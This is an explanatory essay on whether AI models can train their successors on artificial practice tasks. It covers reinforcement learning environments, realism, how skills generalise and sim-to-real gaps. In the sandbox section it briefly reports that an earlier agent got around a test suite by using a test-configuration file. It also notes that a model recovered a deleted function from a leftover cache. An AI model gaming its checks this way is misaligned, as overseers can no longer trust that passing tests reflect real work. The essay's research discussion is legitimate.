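# Whether AI systems can train their successors without realistic training environments

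## What a training environment is and what the question asks

AI companies use their existing models to help build the next ones. The existing models write code, produce training data and set up practice tasks for a successor. A successor is a later AI system whose training earlier AI systems partly designed or carried out. The question is whether this approach can keep working when the practice tasks are artificial and simple, or whether a successor must practise on something that closely resembles real work to be good at it.

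Forecasters care about the answer because several influential forecasts predict that AI will improve very quickly inside a data centre. In the usual sequence, described by the publication Transformer in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI first becomes able to do AI research by itself. Within months it generates the data and training environments for its successor and works out an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a human. The successor then learns one field after another from mostly synthetic material, with a little real data as a check, and in under a year AI can transform the world. AI makes nearly all the practice material in this sequence itself. If that material is good enough, the process needs little from the rest of the economy, and people outside may not notice it until late. The former AI governance researcher Tom Reed disagrees in *The Goodhart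 Singularity* (2026), arguing that competence in most fields takes practice on real problems, which come only from slow, expensive contact with the world.

### One turn of reinforcement learning

A training environment is a setting in which a model attempts tasks, sees the results of its actions and receives a score. In reinforcement learning, a program uses these scores to adjust the model so that it does more of what scored well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) excerpted, called training on automatically checkable rewards the major new stage in making language models that year.

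Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, has an in-house model called Composer. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to create coding tasks for training. An AI agent gets a working codebase with a large set of tests and deletes a feature without breaking the rest. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests check whether the new code works.

Each attempt takes place in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the codebase with its own files and running programs. Over many turns, the model reads files, runs commands, checks the output and edits the code. One complete attempt is called a rollout. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an account of Amazon's sandbox service, describes how, when the model stops, the training program extracts the changes as a patch, applies the patch in a separate sandbox and runs the tests there. The program leaves test-configuration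 files out of the patch because an earlier agent had used one to get around the tests.

The verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, in this case the test suite. Its scoring can be all-or-nothing. In the coding experiments of *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning methods, an attempt scores 1 only if every test for the missing behaviour now passes and every test that passed before still does. Otherwise it scores 0, even if the patch passes nine tests in ten.

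A single attempt teaches little, so the model makes several at each task, in parallel. In *ExecCritic* (2026), whose researchers trained a model to write tests, one round consisted of 16 software issues with 8 attempts at each, or 128 rollouts. The training program then compares attempts at the same task. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an "advantage", which Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write as

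*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ*

where *rᵢ* is the score of attempt *i*, *μ* is the average score in the group and *σ* is the standard deviation (plus a tiny constant, to avoid dividing by zero). Suppose two attempts out of eight rebuild the feature. Then *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The program nudges the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the choices in the two successful rollouts become more probable and the choices in the other six less so. Then the changed model starts on the next batch.

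If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said a task might be dropped once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore stop being useful as the model improves. Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems during the run, so Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones, and the model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks.

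A rollout can also run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), and one score at the end gives little indication of which decision helped. This is a large part of why the method needs so many tasks, and why companies would like AI to make them.

### Five lines of realism

An environment supplies five things: what the model observes, what it can do, what happens after each action, a score, and a distribution of tasks. Li and colleagues formalize most of this as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has a set of hidden states, a set of actions, a rule *P(s′ | s, a)* for the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, a reward, and a rule for how much of the state the model observes. The distribution of tasks corresponds to what Barber and Denain, following older usage, call the distribution over starting states.

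Realism is how closely an environment matches real work on these five lines. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, use four of them (all but the tasks) to take apart the sim-to-real gap, the loss in performance when a model trained in a simulated setting goes to work in the real one. They define the gap as *G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)*, which is the model's result on some measure in simulation minus its result on the same measure in reality. A mismatch can arise on any of the lines:

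- Observations. Real inputs contain typos, irrelevant material and requests in many languages. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which a switch from English to Chinese instructions raised the error rate of GPT-5, a 2025 model, from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, then filled in Chinese values where the software expected English ones.
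- Actions. Training environments tend to offer a few clearly distinct tools, while real workplaces have many that overlap. To close this gap, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company runs a shadow copy of its own product's backend, and the model trains with much the same tools that it will have in use.
- Consequences. Real services time out or return half an answer. People react too, and they are the hard part: Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, write that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.
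- Score. Developers care about readability, speed and cost as well as passing tests. Even the tests are less solid than they look. Yan and colleagues took 500 reference patches (the known solutions to a benchmark's tasks) and found that 15 got different verdicts under different running conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound network access.
- Tasks. Cursor compared jobs from its own engineers' sessions with two public benchmarks. The median real job changed 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in the benchmarks. Its description ran to 390 characters, where public benchmarks had 1,185 to 3,055. Real work was bigger and came with vaguer instructions.

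An environment can be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another. In the deleted-feature exercise, the codebase, the tools and the computer's responses are real, but the task is artificial. No developer asked for it, a complete test suite exists before the work is done, and traces of the finished feature can survive in the files. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, which would have been impossible if the feature had never been written.

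### Why not train on real work?

A model could get realistic practice by working on the real job instead of an imitation, but the setting would have to meet three requirements. Karpathy named them in a passage from November 2025 that Willison also reproduced. The setting has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt. A codebase in a sandbox meets all three. Cursor can snapshot an entire development machine, including its memory, copy it mid-task, and run hundreds of thousands of such machines in one cluster.

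Most real settings fail at least one requirement. Li and colleagues point out that the real world is not reproducible, so every failure has real consequences. The training loop also depends on comparing attempts at the same task, and eight attempts at one negotiation would need eight identical clients, none of whom had heard the other attempts. Efficiency fails wherever the world is slow or dangerous. Li and colleagues give the example of a driving system that learns on public roads, and Transformer gives the example of a drug against ageing, whose effect might take 60 years to show. Rewards are a problem because no program can reliably determine whether a legal strategy was wise or an experiment was worth running. Privacy is a further obstacle, since much real work involves other people's records.

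One exception is Composer, which Jackson and colleagues train on live use. They serve a version to customers, turn the customers' reactions into rewards, update the weights and release the new version, all in about five hours. This works because users respond quickly, mostly within an hour of a suggested edit. The signal is still noisy, and each update takes billions of tokens of interaction. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs. The tension between realism and Karpathy's requirements therefore grows as tasks become longer and involve more people.

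### Three jobs for the older AI

An AI system can help train its successor by improving the learning algorithm, producing data or building environments. A lack of realism causes different problems for each of these methods, which people often conflate.

The learning algorithm is the rule that turns experience into changed weights. A small improvement, which Cursor's engineers made for Composer 2, was to drop the division by *σ* in the formula above, because it magnified trivial differences between attempts that were all equally correct. The ambitious version is an algorithm with far higher sample efficiency, meaning that it needs much less experience to acquire a skill. Here artificial practice may do less harm, because an algorithm can carry over to a new field when a trained model does not. The standard example, which appears in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence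 explosion* (2026), is AlphaZero: a network trained on chess is bad at Go, yet the same learning algorithm mastered both games. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.)

Producing data means writing the material a successor learns from, such as worked solutions or records of successful rollouts. In March 2025, Davidson and Eth's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* already listed generating training data among the things AI did for AI companies. This is fairly simple in mathematics, where a model writes many problems and keeps the ones whose answers are verified as correct. It is less clear how a model could write good examples of work it has never seen done.

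Building environments is the most direct of the three jobs. At Cursor, an AI agent starts from a bare code repository and sets up a runnable version for Composer to train in. The agent can run software to see how it behaves. To simulate a client or a hospital ward convincingly, it would already need to have learned how clients and wards behave. The sceptics whom Transformer interviewed see a catch-22 in which models cannot create data that capture messy settings until they understand those settings, but need the data to understand them.

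### What kind of shortage, and when

"Not enough data" can mean a shortage of quantity, quality or coverage, a distinction Forethought credits to Herbie Bradley. A company short on quantity needs more of what it has, such as more coding environments at the same level of difficulty. A company short on quality needs examples of the same skills at a higher standard, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. A company short on coverage has no data on some skills at all. For example, a collection of finished financial models, however large, contains no record of how an analyst builds one.

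The main risk of unrealistic environments is poor coverage. Another million deleted-feature exercises would add more data, but none would include a client who changes their mind halfway through. Reed's objection is also about coverage. He argues that for most jobs, the available text describes the work or comments on it without recording the steps, so even a more efficient learner would have no examples of those steps to learn from.

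Forethought also divides future progress into three phases, in each of which a shortage could cause delay.

| Phase | What happens | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Companies keep scaling up until AI matches humans at AI research and development | Examples of the poorly documented parts of research, such as judging which ideas deserve an experiment |
| Software intelligence explosion | AI improves AI software ever faster inside a data centre, while the stock of chips grows slowly | Material on techniques AI has only just invented; data better than the best human experts can supply |
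| Broad deployment | AI learns thousands of particular jobs across the economy | Records of how people do those jobs, which their employers may not want to share |

The boundary between the first two rows is what Forethought calls AI-human parity, the point at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers (and no AI from after 2020). The phases would overlap in practice, but the distinction matters because the "real work" that an environment has to resemble changes between them. That work is AI research, which the company does on its own premises, until broad deployment, when it becomes the work of everyone outside the company.

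### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that AI can train its successors without realistic environments has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, realistic environments are unnecessary because enough practice on simple, artificial tasks will produce a successor that is good at real work. In the weak version, realism matters, but AI can make or replace most of it itself, either by building realistic environments or by devising a learning algorithm that needs very little real experience.

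Different evidence bears on each claim. If a model practises on tidy puzzles and then does badly in a sprawling codebase, that counts against the strong claim but not the weak one, since an AI might well be able to build sprawling codebases to practise in. To refute the weak claim, a critic has to name something the training needs that even a highly skilled AI could not produce inside a data centre. Reed attempts this by suggesting that success in many fields depends on preferences that customers and competitors have not yet revealed, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would have nothing to copy.

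Forethought's case for an intelligence explosion depends only on the weak claim. In it, AIs deliberately build virtual tasks that resemble real ones, and they test new learning algorithms on a few real tasks along the way. It also allows for a good deal of real data at the end, with perhaps 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months. Reed would presumably count that as a concession.

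## Whether skills spread beyond the tasks a model was trained on

The strong claim depends on generalisation, which means success on tasks that differ from those used in training. If skills spread widely, crude environments are enough; otherwise, someone has to build realistic environments for each kind of work.

### Easy paths and hard paths

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo set out these two possibilities in 2020, in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can handle the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Ngo pictured training as a search through possible settings of a network's weights. The training program keeps making small changes to the weights that lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does in the training environment. Whether an environment produces AGI then depends on how far generally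 intelligent networks outperform narrow ones there, and on whether small improvements lead towards general intelligence or leave the search stuck at a specialised solution that no small change can improve.

Ngo's "easy paths hypothesis" is that many environments are favourable in both respects, while the "hard paths hypothesis" is that few are, even among large collections of separate tasks. If the second is right, developers will have to find the particular features that lead a network to learn more than narrow skills. Ngo suggested that these might include agents that learn by competing with one another, realistic simulations and certain kinds of human feedback.

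Ngo's main evidence for hard paths came from games. Researchers repeatedly expected tasks such as chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but programs without it won at all three, and each program was useful only in its own game. Ngo explained that neural networks become good at exactly what the feedback rewards. A solution that works on only one task can score as well on it as a solution that would also work elsewhere. Developers have techniques to limit memorisation of the training examples, but nobody knew whether those techniques would also help a skill transfer to a very different task.

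Humans became generally intelligent although nobody designed their environment for it, but Ngo thought this was weak evidence that a designed environment is unnecessary. Only generally intelligent beings ask where intelligence came from, so they will always find that their ancestors' environment was sufficient, however rare such environments are. He listed features that might have mattered for humans, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, dexterous fingers and the benefits of teaching. If all of them were needed together, an engineer would struggle to reproduce the combination.

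To get around this bias, Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which another species gets a brain with as many neurons as a human's, without added weight or energy use, and then only its brain evolves for a hundred million years. If easy paths are common, many species should end up doing advanced mathematics. Ngo expected that most would not, because they are too solitary to need language or lack the limbs to use complex tools. He admitted that this test is still subject to the bias, since other animals share much of their evolutionary history with humans.

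Nobody can run the experiment, so it mainly reflects what Ngo already found plausible. His point about human evolution is stronger, but it only removes an argument for easy paths without adding one for hard paths. The remaining evidence is the record of game-playing programs, each built for a single game. A language model instead starts from an enormous body of human writing on many subjects, and several replies to Ngo relied on that difference.

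### How the replies have fared

One commenter replied that deep learning was not short of environments. The commenter said that poor simulators had not held back work on Go, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on less than one full pass through its text. The commenter also doubted that researchers would ever have so much computing power that their main problem was finding harder tasks to use it on. Ngo conceded that environments were probably not the bottleneck at the time, but said he was concerned about the coming decades.

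The reply was right about 2020 but is now out of date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where models practice using web browsers and spreadsheets. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) opens with the argument that the bottleneck has moved from the size of models to the supply of experience. Cursor's need to keep making harder tasks for Composer 2.5 is the situation the commenter found hard to imagine.

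Another commenter pointed out that human text supplies much of what evolution lacked. Language is hard to evolve because speakers and listeners each gain nothing without the other. A network that learns from human writing avoids this problem, and GPT-3 had already picked up many human concepts that way. Ngo accepted the point and edited his essay.

This reply has held up well, and it also helps to explain where skills spread. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in one domain at a time and tested it in others. Its performance in mathematics, coding and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, improved substantially even when it was trained in a different domain. Performance in domains that are rare in that text was hard to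 improve by training in other domains. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the model already has. If they are right, crude practice works best where people have already written a lot, and Reed's complaint that most jobs leave no written record of their steps becomes more serious.

The same commenter thought that GPT-3 had the wrong architecture and that a better design would learn to reason from the same text. Ngo replied that what a network learns comes from its environment, so no general-purpose design will learn to reason from a task that does not call for reasoning. Developers have since obtained strong reasoning without abandoning GPT-3's basic architecture, the transformer. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, describes the current recipe as transformers plus reinforcement learning in Patel's *AI researchers debate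 how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026). Much of what changed was what the models practised on, which favours Ngo's view. The commenter's broader idea, that some other learner could get far more from the same data, remains open, and Forethought's hope for a better learning algorithm is a version of it.

### The bet on many checkable tasks

AI companies are now testing the easy paths hypothesis at great expense. According to Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), they are betting that a model trained on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of varied environments will become a general problem solver that can work on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. For example, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, ran reinforcement learning for Kimi K3.1 Pro jointly across hundreds of task domains, according to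 Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

Supporters of the bet accept that models need vastly more practice than people do, but argue that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They care about how fast the finished model learns within a session, from the instructions, files and errors in front of it. If it learns well enough this way, and a session can hold six months of material, the model could learn a job much as a new employee does. The practice tasks would then only have to teach it how to learn and persevere.

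Patel doubts this partly because companies buy training for specific tools, such as Excel and web browsers. A model that was about to learn like a person would not need this training, since people do not rehearse every program they might one day use. He acknowledges a good counterargument, that teaching common tools once is more efficient than having every copy learn them on the job. But he thinks most jobs also involve small local skills. His example is a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model for that, but Patel answered that no one can set up a separate training run for every such task in every laboratory.

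Models' uneven abilities also suggest that skills don't spread easily beyond the tasks a model was trained on. Patel said in June that models had progressed much more slowly at operating ordinary computer programs than at coding, although a program can check both. He blamed the difficulty of running thousands of identical attempts on live websites, but noted that models also see less visual material early in training. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in September that models keep running into limits where their judgment is weakest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a sharper contrast in Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, which did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking. US officials had accused Moonshot of training it on the output of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's filters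 block advanced hacking requests, so such training data would have contained little hacking.

The next version of the same model supports the view that skills do spread. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but K3 had scored only 33%, so most of the improvement came without the material aimed at hacking. However, hacking is close to ordinary programming, and some relevant material may have got past the filter.

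Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, has argued both sides of this question. In a passage that Patel quoted in 2025, Millidge wrote that the billions of dollars spent on expert-written examples implied that models still lacked a "critical core of learning". In Patel's September 2026 discussion, he thought it unlikely that AI would end up excellent at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment and at little else, because researchers already see generalisation from reinforcement learning in practice. Published experiments can be used to check how far skills generalise.

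### Training in one subject and testing in others

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, law, finance and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training domain, but eight got worse inside it too. One 14-billion-parameter model trained on code gained about 25 points in coding and 24 elsewhere, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained 30 in coding and lost 23 elsewhere.

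Because those models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on questions that need specialist knowledge. The mathematics copy improved at mathematics and coding but got worse at the knowledge questions. Overall, it gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 in other subjects, and this gap widened during the first pass through the data. A small Llama model given the same mathematics training showed a similar gap but improved in both categories, gaining 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 in other subjects. Skills seemed to spread between subjects with similar step-by-step reasoning, but not from those subjects to law or medicine.

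Some of the losses may come from how a model formats its answers rather than from lost skills. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on code could make a model's output so rigid that the scoring program failed to find its answers to other questions. A few examples of the right format might fix this, whereas a missing skill would take more work.

The starting model matters as much as the training subject. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and the two models' performance moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics and coding. On BoxNet, a planning task, Qwen's success rate on a single try rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

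Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which an AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let *old(z)* be the chance that it picks strategy *z* on a new problem before training, and *new(z)* the chance afterwards. For each training problem *i*, let *qᵢ(z)* and *pᵢ(z)* be the chances of picking *z* on that problem before and after training, and let *cᵢ* measure how much the AI's internal representation of the new problem overlaps with that of problem *i*. Then

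*new(z) ∝ old(z) × ∏ᵢ [pᵢ(z) / qᵢ(z)]^cᵢ*

Suppose an AI reasons step by step in half its attempts at a planning puzzle and tries every option in the other half. Training on one mathematics problem has raised step-by-step reasoning on that problem from 40% to 80% of attempts and cut trying every option from 60% to 20%. With an overlap of 1, the weight of step-by-step reasoning on the puzzle doubles and the weight of trying every option falls to a third, so the AI now reasons step by step in 86% of its attempts at the puzzle. Its success rate rises from 50% to 86% if only step-by-step reasoning solves the puzzle, but falls to 14% if only trying every option does.

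On this account, the same practice can help or harm depending on which habits it strengthens. Qwen's behaviour is consistent with this. Over 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though the original model might have used it if sampled more times.

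The variety of the training tasks may matter more than their realism. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and the other on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds. The version trained on synthetic problems did better at mathematics, though neither version was trained on it. This is good evidence for crude environments, although contest problems are also far from professional work.

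### Agents in unfamiliar settings

Mathematics and coding questions test reasoning, but real work also requires a model to act in environments whose rules it does not know. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text-based environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), household chores (ALFWorld), a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft) and a simple grid world (BabyAI).

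Each model's score rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment where it had trained. In the other four environments, the average gain was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. These averages combine gains in some cases with losses in others. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search bar. Training on BabyAI instead lowered the shopping score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and the model had come to rely on a list that the shopping environment did not provide.

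Skills spread much better within one environment than between environments. After practice on only the easy shopping tasks, the larger model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Learning how the shop worked prepared the model for harder orders. The experiment counts against the idea that any interactive practice is enough, but suggests that one environment per type of workplace could cover a wide range of tasks there. Training on all five environments together, which is closer to what the companies are doing, gave consistently strong results.

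A model's ability to use feedback can also spread beyond the tasks it was trained on. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems over several turns with a teacher's comments. The model then made better use of comments on its code, though its first attempts at coding were no better than before. This is encouraging for supporters of the bet, who expect practice to improve how a model learns within a session more than what it knows at the start.

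### From short tasks to long ones

Short tasks take little work to build and are easy to score, so an AI that makes its own practice material would tend to make them. Patel suspects that short tasks do not prepare a model for long ones. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it has to serve long ones. Amodei was talking about how much text a model handles at once, not how many dependent decisions a task needs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the two and still finds that skill at single steps does not guarantee reliable work over many steps.

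*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by joining school-level mathematics problems into chains, so that the answer to one problem became a number in the next, and rewarding only a correct final answer. The model, Qwen-2.5-3B, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved about 0.828² = 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.1%. The gap must come from the chaining itself, for example from having to keep track of earlier results.

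| Training | 1 problem | 2 in a chain | 3 in a chain | 5 in a chain | 8 in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Chains of 5 only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Chains of 1, then 2, up to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

More practice on single problems barely helped the model solve chains of problems. Training only on the longest chains also failed, because the model got too few right to learn from. Gradually increasing the length worked, and the skill carried over slightly to chains longer than any in training. It also spread to other subjects. The score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. The score on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas training on single problems had lowered it to 12.4%. The geometry score fell from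 3.7% to 2.6%.

The material here was very artificial, with a babysitter's wages determining the price of a wallet. It helped because later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in real work. An AI could easily build that dependence into its practice tasks. But going from five steps to eight is a much smaller jump than going from an afternoon's work to a month's, and accuracy at eight steps was still only 2.2%.

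### A result that would separate the hypotheses

Most of these experiments involved small models and one or a few training domains, while the companies are betting on large models and thousands of environments. A poor result from a single domain therefore does not refute the bet. A fairer test would measure how much of the benefit of direct practice a model gets from practising elsewhere:

*t = (score after practice elsewhere − starting score) / (score after direct practice − starting score)*

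When *t* is 1, training in another environment helps as much as training in the target environment. When *t* is 0, it doesn't help, and when *t* is negative, it hurts performance. For Xi and colleagues' larger model in the shop environment, *t* is about 0.32 after training on SearchQA and about −0.32 after training on BabyAI. The average over all 20 pairs of environments is about 0.12.

The decisive experiment would raise the number of crude environments from ten to several thousand while keeping the total amount of training fixed. It would leave one whole family of work out of training, then test the model on long, realistic tasks from that family. If easy paths are common, *t* should keep climbing towards 1 as environments are added. If they are rare, *t* should level off well below 1 and jump only when developers add environments from the missing family. Existing scaling results do not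 settle this. In *Agent-World* (2026), for instance, going from none to about 2,000 environments raised the average score on four tool-use tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500, but the training environments also involved tool use.

Moonshot came close to running such an experiment when it removed the hacking material. With K3's 33% as the starting score and 90.5% as the score after direct practice, *t* is about 0.83, nearly seven times the average in Xi and colleagues' experiment. Training across hundreds of domains and the similarity of hacking to programming may each explain part of the difference. To tell these explanations apart, a company would have to leave out a skill that isn't similar to anything in the training, such as negotiation, where human text records few of the steps and other people's reactions determine the outcome.

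## How differences between simulated and real tasks affect a trained model

A model can fail at work that its training left out, or at work it has practised thousands of times if the practice version behaved differently from the real one. Robotics researchers have studied the second problem, the sim-to-real gap, extensively, and Liu and colleagues argue that developers of language-model agents are now rediscovering it piecemeal. They want developers to adopt the robotics framework, whose four parts (observation, action, transition and reward) are the first four lines of realism described earlier.

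### Four places where a simulator can be wrong

A simulated robot may receive perfect camera images, while a real robot's images are noisy, late or partly blocked. This difference is an observation gap. A language-model agent observes text, and small flaws in text can have large effects. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected failures that developers had reported in public code repositories. In one, a user's typo ended up in the name of a tool the agent tried to call, which crashed the software that handles such calls.

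In an action gap, the agent's options differ from those it had in training. Robot simulators often assume that motors carry out each command exactly and immediately, but real motors don't. A software agent's options are its tools. Zhou and colleagues list another failure, in which OpenAI's software for building agents froze when two servers offered tools with the same name.

A transition gap is a difference between simulation and reality in what happens after an action. A simulated floor may have the wrong friction, and a simulated tool may never be slow or fail. LangChain, a framework for building agents, set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent could wait forever for a slow reply.

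A reward gap occurs when the training score leaves out something that matters in real use. Liu and colleagues point out that agents tend to learn to be accurate but ignore delay and cost. Suppose two tools do the same job, and one has "Budget" in its name but a higher price in its description. An agent that never paid for tools in training had no reason to read the price. When Zhou and colleagues set up such choices, the most common mistake was picking a tool because of its name.

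They also measured how much each kind of mismatch hurts performance by altering 199 tool-use requests in 22 ways and testing 21 models, most with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| Component | What the researchers changed | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos, reworded requests, reworded tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
| Action | Extra tools with the same name or a similar function | 10 to 20 points |
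| Transition | The first tool call returns an error | About 30 points |
| Reward | Misleading names, prices and response times for similar tools | About 40 points |

Larger models did not reliably handle failed calls better. Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points when the first call failed, while Qwen3-8B lost 29.3. In one small model, 53% of failures after an error were wrong calls. In the other 47%, the model gave up and wrote a message, often advising the user to try again later.

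These figures come from a stress test, so they don't predict losses in ordinary use. The first call failed every time, which would rarely happen with a real service. The small observation loss covers only typos and rewording. Switching from English to Chinese caused a much larger loss in the tests that Liu and colleagues cite. The reward category here means misleading information about tools, so readers can infer little from it about faulty verifiers, for which there is separate evidence.

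### How small errors add up

Suppose that a simulator departs from reality with probability *e* at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one departure in *H* steps is

*1 − (1 − e)^H*

If a simulator has an independent 0.1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 9.5% over 100 steps and about 86% over 2,000. A simulator accurate enough for a short exercise will therefore probably make an error somewhere in a long project.

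If *e* is the largest error in any situation, the formula also limits the possible harm. If a model succeeds in 95% of simulated attempts at a pass-or-fail task and its behaviour stays fixed, its real success rate over 100 steps must be at least about 85%. Over 2,000 steps, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 9%, which is nearly useless to a developer.

The real success rate could still be 95% in both cases, because many differences do no harm. A wrong timestamp in a log file rarely matters, and an agent that meets an unexpected error can often run the command again. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static gets the television's picture wrong at every moment, but this does not harm training if the static has no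 effect on the task.

A result called the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, extends this reasoning to tasks with rewards along the way. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

*|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ·ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *V(s)* is the total reward that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can expect in the real environment from starting state *s*, and *V̂(s)* is what the same policy can expect in the simulator.
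- *γ*, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward *t* steps ahead counts *γ^t* times its face value, so *1/(1 − γ)*, the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter.
- *ε_R* is the simulator's largest error in the expected reward of any state, where rewards run from 0 to 1.
- *ε_T* is its largest error in predicting the next state, adding up the differences in probability over all possible next states. If the simulator moves a probability of *e* from the right states to wrong ones, *ε_T* is *2e*, because the right states lose *e* and the wrong ones gain it.

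*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the effective horizon, while the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the horizon. Transition errors grow faster because a wrong transition can put the agent in the wrong state for every later step, whereas a wrong reward affects only one step.

Lobel and Parr showed that the lemma is too pessimistic over long horizons. It counts new errors at every step even in attempts that have already gone wrong, so the errors can eventually add up to more than 100% of the probability. Their corrected limit is

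*1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))*

The table applies both limits to a simulator with correct rewards and *e* = 0.1%. It gives the largest possible error as a share of the most reward any policy could earn.

| Effective horizon | Original lemma | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 2,000 steps | 200% | 67% |

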